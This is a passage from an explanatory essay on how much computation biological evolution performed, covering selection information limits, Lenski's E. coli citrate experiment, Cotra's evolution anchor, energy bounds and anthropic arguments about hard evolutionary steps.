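Many biologists thought this number implausibly low. John Maynard Smith replied in 1968 that replacements do not each need a separate set of deaths. If animals compete for limited food or territory and those carrying the most unfavourable variants lose, a single death can remove several such variants. Many of those deaths would also have happened anyway.

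In 1961, Motoo Kimura expressed Haldane's cost of selection in bits of information. Moving a variant from frequency p0 to fixation adds log2(1/p0) bits, which is Haldane's ln(1/p0) divided by ln 2 (about 0.69). If selection removes about 0.2 of the population per generation, it can add at most 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that the ancestors of higher organisms had accumulated about 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began, roughly 500 million years ago.

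Robert Worden applied a similar limit to the brain in *A speed limit for evolution* (1995). He argued that selection on any part of the body limits how fast the genetic information expressed there can grow, and that the limit for the brain is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. By this limit, the designs of human and chimpanzee brains could differ by at most about five kilobytes, or 40,000 bits.

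A larger population doesn't help much in any of these calculations. The physicist David MacKay showed in a 2003 textbook that sex can change the result dramatically. In his model, a genome consists of G binary digits, and fitness is the number of digits in the good state. Each generation the population doubles, and the fitter half survives. This selection yields about one bit per generation without sex. When organisms reproduce sexually, each child takes each digit at random from one of its two parents, so the children's fitness varies by an amount proportional to the square root of G, and selection raises average fitness by an amount of that order.

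For a genome of G = 10^8 digits, a sexual population gains a few thousand bits of information per generation at first, compared with one bit for an asexual population. A sexual population that starts with half its digits right can get almost all of them right in about 25,000 generations, while an asexual one needs tens of millions. The sexual population can also tolerate a mutation rate of about 1/√G per digit instead of 1/G. The model favours sex because it assumes that each digit helps independently and that inheritance shuffles all the digits freely. When a benefit depends on a particular combination of genes, sex can break up the combination.

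Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They ask how differently a population would be likely to turn out with selection than without it, and measure the difference in bits. If selection fixes n particular letters that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits, because it takes two bits to specify one of four letters. The gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. C measures how unequally the members of the population reproduce. In full it is the sum, over all genotypes, of x × w × log2(w), where x is a genotype's frequency and w its fitness relative to the average. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is exactly one bit.

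The factor N arises because every birth involves choosing one or two parents, and selection can influence each choice by C bits on average. The earlier limits lacked this factor because their models left out chance, so selection alone had to replace each variant. In a real population, variants become more or less common by chance anyway, and weak selection only needs to shift the odds. Hledík and colleagues found that up to N bits per unit of C are possible when selection on each variant is weak. When selection is so strong that a new variant takes over in one generation, the yield falls to a single bit.

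They illustrate the limit with an effective population of 10^4 humans and a C of 0.03 bits, which allow about 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They consider this unlikely, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

| Limit | Maximum per generation | Maximum over 240,000 human generations |
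|---|---|---|
| Haldane, 1957 | 1/300 of a replacement | 800 replacements |
| Kimura, 1961 | 0.29 bits | 70,000 bits |
| Worden, 1995 | A fraction of a bit for the brain | 40,000 bits for the brain |
| MacKay, without sex | About 1 bit | 240,000 bits |
| MacKay, with sex, 10^8 digits | A few thousand bits at first | Nearly all 10^8 digits |
| Hledík and colleagues, with sex | 600 bits | 1.4 × 10^8 bits |

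The last row differs from Kimura's by a factor of 2,000. If Haldane, Kimura and Worden were right, the number of generations limited the information gained through selection, and extra organisms added almost nothing. Under the newer limit, the maximum gain is proportional to population size times generations, which is the number of births in the idealised population. For humans, this comes to at most 0.06 bits per birth. A count of births based on effective population sizes can therefore serve as an upper bound on the information gained, although the real gain may have been far lower.

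The limit applies to each interbreeding population separately, so the 3 × 10^30 nematode births do not add up to a single store of information. Thousands of species may have evolved the same adaptations independently.

Mutation constantly erodes information, so there is also a limit on how much a population can maintain. For asexual organisms, Hledík and colleagues cite a maximum of the order of ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is, which again grows only with the logarithm of population size. With sex and weak selection, a population can maintain up to about N/μ bits per unit of C as long as Nμ is small. For humans that is far more than the genome can hold, so genome length is probably a tighter limit than mutation.

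An evolutionary algorithm has to run the fitness function on each candidate, so a larger population takes more computation per generation. Breeding only from the very best candidates speeds up early progress but uses up the diversity that later progress depends on. An engineer would therefore have to choose a population size and a strength of selection, and nature's values are unlikely to be the ones that require the least computation.

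### A count of trials in twelve flasks

Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 that lets us compare a number of births with an actual discovery. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the descendants of a single cell, and they have grown in flasks of sugar solution ever since. Each day, a researcher moves one percent of every population to fresh solution, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples that it can later revive.

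The solution contains a little glucose and a large amount of citrate. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell but cannot take it in as food when oxygen is present. A mutant that could do so would have a large food supply to itself. For more than 30,000 generations, no such mutant appeared in any flask.

Each population reaches about 5 × 10^8 cells a day, so 30,000 generations produce about 2 × 10^12 births. That is enough for every single-letter mutation to occur several hundred times, although the daily transfer discards 99 percent of the cells and most new mutants with them. A forecaster who treated births as trials would have concluded that the change was impossible or needed more than one mutation.

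One population then evolved the ability to use citrate. Citrate users made up about 0.5 percent of its cells at generation 31,500 and 19 percent at generation 32,500, but fell back to 1.1 percent by generation 33,000. Blount and colleagues think that cells unable to use citrate had acquired a mutation that made them better at using glucose, and were outcompeting the citrate users. The early citrate users grew very poorly on citrate, but further mutations improved their growth, and within another 500 generations the population had expanded several-fold.

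The long wait had two possible explanations. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have needed an earlier mutation that made the final step possible. Blount and colleagues distinguished the two by reviving frozen cells from different generations and letting them evolve again. If only one rare mutation was necessary, old and recent cells should have evolved the trait equally often.

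| Replay | Set-up | New citrate users | Generations their founders came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 populations in flasks for about 3,700 generations | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Second | 340 plates containing citrate, about 1.3 × 10^11 cells | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Third | 2,800 plates containing citrate, about 4 × 10^13 cells | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Tests of 8.4 × 10^12 ancestral cells and another 9 × 10^12 cells from the first 15,000 generations produced none. The tendency for later generations to succeed more often was statistically strong in the first two replays and weaker in the third, where two successes came from a single clone of generation 20,000. The combined results of all three replays would be very unlikely if the starting generation made no difference. The second replay produced more than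 half as many successes as the third with 300 times fewer cells, so the number of cells alone was a poor guide to the outcome.

Blount and colleagues found that the ancestral cells gained the ability to use citrate at a rate below 3.6 × 10^−13 per division. Later cells did so at about 6.6 × 10^−13, roughly 760 times lower than the rate of an ordinary single-letter mutation. At that rate, even a well-prepared population in one of Lenski's flasks would produce a citrate user only about once in 3,000 days, or 20,000 generations, though the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Blount's group later traced the final step to a DNA duplication that placed a copy of the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. A count of single-letter changes does not include such rearrangements.

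The other populations have still not evolved the ability to use citrate. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that the experiment has passed 70,000 generations, which amounts to roughly 6 × 10^13 births across the twelve flasks. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, connect the delay to competition. While large improvements in glucose use were still available, a cell that could barely use citrate had little chance against cells with those improvements. The population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until that competition eased.

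In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and isolated 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations, far sooner than in Lenski's flasks. John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin argued in a commentary that the long delay in Lenski's flasks came from intermittent selection, since using citrate gave an advantage only between the glucose running out and the next transfer. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, continue to dispute how much Lenski's experiment reveals about historical accident.

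The direct-selection experiment does not explain why later cells did better than earlier ones in the replays, since all the cells on a given set of plates faced the same conditions. Earlier mutations evidently helped. But the experiment does show that the wait depended heavily on how consistently the environment favored the ability. The same species needed more than 10^12 births in one set of conditions and a few days of growth in another, so an engineer who can choose the conditions may need far fewer trials than nature did.

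## Turning organisms into computation

To compare evolution's search with a computer's, a forecaster has to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to simulate the organisms. A count of births isn't enough, because some animals take very little computation to simulate and others take an enormous amount.

For a large brain, testing a candidate takes far more computation than generating it. Copying a human genome of 3 × 10^9 letters with a few random changes takes a few billion operations, if each letter takes one. To test the resulting brain, the computer has to run it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age. One test therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, some 300 trillion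 times the computation needed to generate the candidate.

The gap is much smaller for simple animals. A laboratory roundworm has a genome of 10^8 letters, and Cotra assumes that its nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s. Over a two-week life this comes to about 10^10 FLOP, only a hundred times the computation needed to copy the genome. Testing candidates still takes far more computation than generating them, so a forecaster can ignore the generating step and count only the computation in nervous systems.

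This changes which of the earlier uncertainties matter. If a computer simulates every neuron alive at each moment, the amount of computation depends on the number of neurons and the length of the period, not on the birth rate. A thousand worms replaced every ten days take as much computation as a thousand replaced every hundred days. Eggs that die before growing neurons require no computation. The number of selection trials doesn't matter either, since a worm with no new mutation takes as much computation as one with a useful mutation.

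An engineer could avoid much of this computation. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a good test of competence would take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain throughout its natural life. A total for all neurons therefore estimates the computation needed to repeat evolution's tests in full, including the ones an engineer would cut short.

### Shulman and Bostrom's range

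Shulman and Bostrom meant their figure of 10^25 neurons to be high, and assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly. Honeybees and ants have more, at almost a million and 250,000, but Shulman and Bostrom note that most smaller insects may have only a few thousand.

The censuses suggest that Shulman and Bostrom's figure is high, at least for land. At 3,000 neurons each, the 10^19 land arthropods would have 3 × 10^22 neurons. Soil nematodes add about 10^23, and ants and termites a few times 10^22. The total is around 2 × 10^23, a fiftieth of their figure. The rest of their allowance has to cover the sea, where nobody has made a comparable count.

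The next input is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how detailed the simulation is. Shulman and Bostrom give 1,000 operations for an extremely simple model and 1.2 million for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electric currents across a neuron's membrane. Multicompartmental models, which divide each neuron into many connected segments, need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as the Hodgkin–Huxley model. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units could need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple one.

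To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than nature:

FLOP/s = neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × (years simulated ÷ years of running time)

With 10^25 neurons, this rate is 10^34 times the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron. Multiplying the rate by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of operations, which does not depend on how long the computer takes.

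| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in one year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

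Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their inputs give the same upper bound, but the lower bound should be 10^34. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get only one operation every 17 minutes. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the models that need the least computation twice, but they don't show their working. The range appears twice, uncorrected, in the copy of the paper on Bostrom's website.

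The error conflicts with their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not close the gap. They assumed that ordinary computers take about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so a century adds almost 15 orders of magnitude. Starting from the 10^16 FLOP/s of the fastest supercomputer of the time, a century of progress would reach about 10^31 and almost close the gap to the printed lower figure. With a lower figure of 10^34, the gap is 18 orders of magnitude and would take 120 years to close, so their conclusion holds.

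The estimates in the table span ten orders of magnitude solely because they use different neuron models. An engineer who wants intelligent programs could use any network that learns and behaves as well as a fly does, without accurately copying the fly's neurons. This favours the models that need less computation, but nobody knows whether they leave out something that evolution relied on. The most detailed models give the safest upper bound, although that bound includes the computation needed to simulate a lot of biology that may have nothing to do with intelligence.

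### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her report uses several quantities from biology as reference points, and she calls the largest of them the evolution anchor. It is the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

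The animals in this formula are like nematodes. Cotra used the middle of her range for the nematode population and assigned each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, which is close to one operation per second for each of its roughly 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is nearly as much, but far fewer people were alive during most of human evolution, while the number of tiny animals has probably changed little. Cotra concluded that the "average ancestor" was tiny and used the worm figure for the entire period.

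The word "ancestor" is misleading, because 10^21 is an estimate for a whole phylum of many species, not for one ancestral population. Cotra's total is for the biosphere, though it leaves out every animal except nematodes. The other animals make little difference on land, where 10^19 mites, springtails and insects with 3,000 neurons each would add only a tenth, assuming the same computation per neuron. Replacing 10^21 with the soil census figure of 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes would cut her total by about half.

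Cotra puts the period at 600 million years (1.9 × 10^16 seconds) when she dates the first neurons and at about a billion years (3.2 × 10^16 seconds) when she sums up. She rounds to 10^16 seconds. Without the rounding, the total would be 2 × 10^41 or 3 × 10^41 FLOP, but the inputs are so uncertain that the difference hardly matters.

She considers two sources of computation that the formula omits. Neurons had simpler precursors, which may also have done relevant work, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA could take more computation than simulating the nervous system. A rough calculation supports the second concern. An adult laboratory worm has about 1,000 cells, each with two copies of its genome, for a total of 2 × 10^11 letters of DNA. Even one operation per letter per second would be 20 million times the 10^4 FLOP/s estimated for the worm's nervous system. A simulation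 would hardly need to track each letter every second, but the comparison shows how small the estimate for the nervous system is.

Cotra also sees ways to use less computation than evolution did, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She left the anchor at 10^41 anyway, partly to make up for the computation she had omitted, and called this an "easy fudge". She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

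### Comparing the two totals

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a corrected range of 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's give 10^41 FLOP, about a third of the low end of that range. If the printed 10^31 FLOP/s were right, the low end would be 3 × 10^38 FLOP, about 300 times smaller than Cotra's figure.

The near-agreement at the low end is partly a coincidence. Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's number, and her rounded period is a third of theirs. But her 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is equivalent to 33 FLOP/s per neuron, which is 3 to 33 times what their least demanding models require. If Shulman and Bostrom had used her figure per neuron, their total would have been about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times hers.

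Assigning the same FLOP/s to every neuron also gives the human brain less computation relative to a nematode's than assigning the same FLOP/s to every synapse would. A nematode neuron has about 25 synapses, while a human neuron has thousands. Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain is roughly 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 300 times her figure for a worm's neuron. Shulman and Bostrom mention that humans have many synapses per neuron but don't adjust their calculation for it.

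Measuring brain activity instead of counting organisms also narrows the gap between worms and people. The human line averaged 10^5 to 10^6 members at a time over six million years. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they performed 2 × 10^34 to 2 × 10^35 FLOP. This is a slight overestimate, since early members had smaller brains. Soil nematodes have had about 10^19 times as many births, but Cotra's total for nematodes is only 500,000 times the upper figure for the human line. Which animals are included still matters, but much less than in a count of organisms.

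### The cost of an environment

Neither calculation includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that a neuron's activity depends on the stimuli it receives, so simulating neurons also requires simulating their environment. A program that learns to play Go, for example, needs a board as well as a player. He accepts that repeating evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence, but he thinks Cotra's figure could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

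Jennifer Lin had made a similar point in a review of Cotra's report. Ahuja and Schmidt write in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that she argued a rerun needs a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the world. She didn't expect the environment to delay progress, given how good virtual reality already was, but thought it might take up a significant share of the computing.

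Lin also suggested bounding the search by the number of possible brain designs, but that number is too large to be a useful bound for any realistic brain. The 302 neurons of a laboratory worm form 90,902 ordered pairs. If each pair is either connected or not, there are about 10^27,000 possible wiring diagrams, and checking them one by one would take more computation than all the other estimates in this debate combined.

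Sempere gives examples of how much computation an environment might require, but no total. Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and he cites a planned weather supercomputer capable of 6 × 10^16. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated a range by supposing that the Minecraft hardware and an older supercomputer, which simulated the atmosphere at up to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, each ran for a billion years. This gave 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They point out that the real figure could be lower, since a computer can simulate a day of weather in much less than a day. Even the larger estimate is only a few trillionths of 10^41 FLOP, and Sempere's weather supercomputer would add less than a millionth over the same period.

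These figures assume that all the animals share one world, and they don't account for whether that world has enough detail. If 10^21 worms shared the Minecraft hardware, each would get one operation every 63 years. On the older weather computer, each would get one about every ten months. Global weather models divide the atmosphere into cells that are kilometres across, so they contain no soil for a worm to crawl through or food for it to eat.

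At the other extreme, every animal has its own simulated environment. If each of 10^21 worms had the Minecraft hardware to itself, the environments would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP over Cotra's 10^16 seconds. That is 50 million times the computation needed for the nervous systems, so the evolution anchor would be almost entirely an estimate of the computation needed for environments.

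Someone who replied to Sempere considered how detailed a simulated world could be without adding much to the total computation. If the environment may use 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or 40 percent of what the neurons use, almost 10^10 FLOP/s is available for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Each plot of ten metres by ten could then have the equivalent of a good graphics card. Sempere doubted that the world could be divided so neatly, because animals and objects move between plots and the computers would have to keep the boundaries consistent. Divided among the worms instead, the same total gives each one 4,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings, which is too little to simulate even a worm's environment well.

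The Minecraft hardware can perform 50 million times as many operations per second as a nematode's nervous system, but only a two-thousandth as many as a human brain. Giving every person a separate game world would therefore add almost nothing to the computation needed to simulate people. So the environment could undermine the estimate mainly because Cotra's total consists of such tiny animals, and an engineer who began with larger brains would largely avoid the problem.

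Cotra expects environments to take substantially less computation than the agents trained in them. This is reasonable for the large models she considers likely to be transformative, but harder to defend for a rerun of evolution that begins with what she describes as a randomly connected nerve net of a few dozen cells.

The environment can also differ from nature. Shulman and Bostrom note that some AI programs develop in very abstract settings, such as simple games or mathematical proofs, and argue that a setting designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of the ancestral one. Others who replied to Sempere imagined evolution running for an extremely long time on fairly simple games. Candidates can also serve as one another's environment, as when a program improves by playing against itself.

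Nobody has shown which of these settings would be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest world that could produce intelligence and gave up. They considered simulating only the detail that human senses can detect, but this would leave out microorganisms, which affected human evolution without being seen. They also saw that the more they simplified the world, the less their estimate reflected what evolution did. The two neuron-based totals therefore bound the computation needed to rerun evolution only if an environment that takes little computation to simulate can produce intelligence.

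### Simulating every atom

A forecaster could remove the doubt about missing detail by simulating everything. The blogger meanderingmoose, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, argued that neurons are only part of what evolution computed and that a true upper bound needs a simulation at the level of molecules, because evolution works by changing DNA. The estimate, as Ahuja and Schmidt set it out, is:

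10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

It allows one operation per atom per second. The original post gave 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo, since the factors multiply to 10^60.

Despite its size, this is not a safe upper bound. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^−15 seconds, so each atom needs at least 10^15 operations per simulated second. This raises the total to 10^75 or more, before counting the forces between atoms, which Ahuja and Schmidt note make large systems require disproportionately more computation. The factor of a million for everything besides people is arbitrary, and it brings the number of atoms to only 10^44, fewer than the atmosphere alone contains.

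A correct version of the calculation would bound the computation needed to rerun evolution at the level of atoms, but the answer would be too large to be useful in practice. Shulman and Bostrom call complete microphysical accuracy "utterly infeasible" and doubt that anyone would need it.

### Limits from energy

We can also check these totals against a physical limit, without counting any animals. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Life on Earth had a limited supply of energy, so this minimum, called Landauer's limit, bounds the number of irreversible operations it could have carried out.

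Ege Erdil used this argument in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and arrived at 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt give the steps. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates about as much back into space. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, this energy could pay for 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then reduced the number for four reasons:

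- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times as expensive.
- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than Landauer's limit.
- Evolution used only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy.

Together these reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude and leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure corresponds to 10^36 FLOP a year for a billion years.

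Only the first reduction follows from physics alone. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts Landauer's limit at about 10^−19 joules for a 32-bit FLOP. At that limit, all the sunlight Earth absorbed in a billion years could have powered 4 × 10^52 FLOP. Erdil's lower figure depends on judgements about how inefficient life is, although he describes it as very loose and "sufficiently big to be safe".

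Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the estimate by replacing Landauer's limit with the energy efficiency of people. In their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, they divide Earth's energy by the energy used per FLOP, counting either the human brain alone or the whole body. They argue that the average joule of sunlight produced less computation than a joule in a person, so either result should be an upper bound. Their bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 using the body, both somewhat below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

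Ahuja and Schmidt's numbers do not follow from the method they describe. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s each operation uses 2 × 10^−14 joules. A billion years of sunlight comes to 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Using a whole body's 100 watts instead gives 4 × 10^46. Both results are more than a million times the published bounds, and Ahuja and Schmidt do not explain the difference in their write-up, which they published as an unpolished draft that they had not fully checked. Until someone explains the gap, their figures should not replace Cotra's.

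The recalculated figure fits well with Erdil's 10^45 FLOP. His assumptions about temperature, erasures and inefficiency imply that a FLOP takes between 3 × 10^−15 and 3 × 10^−13 joules, and the human brain's energy use per FLOP falls within that range. He also assumed that evolution used at most a hundredth of the energy. Applying that reduction to 2 × 10^47 gives 2 × 10^44 to 2 × 10^45 FLOP.

Primary production provides a check on the reduction. It now fixes 200 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and sugar stores about 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so the yearly total is 8 × 10^21 joules. This is 0.2 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, which is within Erdil's range. If all of this energy had gone to brains as efficient as ours for a billion years, they would have performed 4 × 10^44 FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is far below this ceiling, as expected, because most living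 matter has no neurons and animals use much of their energy outside the brain.

The energy estimates bound the computation that nature performed, not the computation needed to simulate nature, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. A simulation may need many operations to reproduce what a cell does in a single chemical reaction, so rerunning evolution could take more computation than Earth's energy supply would suggest. The more detailed neuron models in Shulman and Bostrom's range can exceed 4 × 10^44 FLOP without contradicting physics because their totals count the operations needed to describe a neuron in detail, rather than the computation the neuron performs.

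Today's chips use about 10^−11 joules per FLOP, according to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*. At that rate, the anchor's 10^41 FLOP would take 10^30 joules, as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in 250,000 years.

### How much each input matters

The neuron model and the environment affect the total far more than the number of animals does. The effects below are relative to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP unless the table gives a separate range.

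| Input | Values | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate | Any rate that keeps the standing population the same | None |
| Length of the period | 600 million or 1 billion years | Less than a factor of two |
| Number of nematodes | 10^20 to 10^22 | Ten times lower to ten times higher |
| Number of neurons | 3 × 10^23 (Cotra) to 10^25 (Shulman and Bostrom) | Up to 30 times higher |
| Animals included | Only the human line since the split from chimpanzees | 500,000 to 5 million times lower |
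| Detail of the neuron model | 1 to 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron | A range of ten orders of magnitude |
| DNA of worm-sized animals | One operation per letter per second | 20 million times higher |
| One shared environment | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP | Too small to notice |
| A separate environment for each animal | Minecraft hardware for each of 10^21 worms | 50 million times higher |
| Every atom | One operation per atom per second, probably far too few | At least 10^19 times higher |
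| More efficient search | Savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (Shulman and Bostrom) | Lower by the same amount |

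## Whether Earth was lucky

Observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, an extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom imagine. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 10^k, the search behind each success is 10^k times Earth's, because the planets where evolution failed are part of the search. At one planet in a million, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP would become 10^47.

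In his slides, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most civilisations would live on planets without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not so hard. Finding intelligence on Earth is not the same kind of evidence, because any civilisation would find intelligence on its own planet, however hard it was to evolve.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

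How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. Suppose you know the set-up and learn that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

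Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes far more likely, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. The probability of heads is now 1/(1 + 1/100), or 100/101.

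The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your room is one of the first ten cancels this advantage. Ten people occupy those rooms either way, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

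If the reference class is evolved civilisations, then under SSA our existence is not evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every civilisation in the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. We can still learn from other traits. If we initially thought it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, finding it here would make the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

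The self-indication assumption (SIA) almost settles the question in favour of easy evolution. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it evolved on one in 10^1000. Under SIA, someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should favour the first by that factor. Even evidence favouring the second by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

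Even so, SIA does not entirely remove the correction for luck. We find ourselves on an old planet with no sign of aliens, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. SIA also has consequences that many people reject. Under SIA, anyone who gives a probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Someone who rejects SIA for this reason needs evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee we would see.

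### Intelligence in other animals

Clever animals in other lineages are evidence about whether Earth was lucky, even under SSA, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved at least once among our own ancestors.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be as intelligent as the great apes. Evolving this level of intelligence from a primitive nervous system therefore probably did not take extraordinary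 luck.

Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which luck could still have been decisive:

- The brains of these animals may work in ways that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence. A chess program can beat people at chess without being a step towards general intelligence.
- All these animals share the same planet, and their common ancestor already had neurons. If neurons evolved only once, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. A separate origin of neurons in comb jellies, which biologists still dispute, would weaken this possibility.
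- The common ancestor may have had some less obvious feature that later made intelligence possible. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the ancestor of those lineages already had.
- The final step to human-level intelligence has no parallel in another lineage.

The last point is weaker than it looks. The first species to reach human-level intelligence may take over the niche and wipe out its closest rivals, as modern humans may have done to other human species. Most civilisations would then find no other species as intelligent on their planet, even if the final step were easy.

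### Why hard steps look alike

The timing of evolution is a second kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear on Earth. He saw no reason for the time evolution needs to be close to a star's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few civilisations that exist must have appeared before their stars died, often fairly late. Carter concluded that intelligence is rare and that its evolution included one or more hard steps, each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable.

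Suppose that a step has a small, constant chance r of happening each year once the previous step is complete. The chance that it happens within t years is about r × t, provided t is much shorter than the average wait of 1/r years. For n such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all is about

r1 × r2 × … × rn × t^n / n!

The formula divides by n! because n random dates can fall in n! different orders, and only one is right. The chance of success grows as t^n, so doubling the time makes success four times as likely with two steps and 128 times as likely with seven.

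If T is a planet's habitable period, then among planets where all n steps happen within T, the share that finish by an earlier time t is (t/T)^n. The rates r1 to rn cancel out. On these lucky planets, the steps are scattered like n random dates across the habitable period, however difficult each step was. On average they divide the period into n + 1 equal intervals, and the last interval is the time left after intelligence appears.

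Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, applied this result to the history of life. In an analogy that Shulman and Bostrom quote, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about successful attempts. In one, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so we can learn almost nothing from the times about which lock was the hardest. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take a similar time in a successful attempt.

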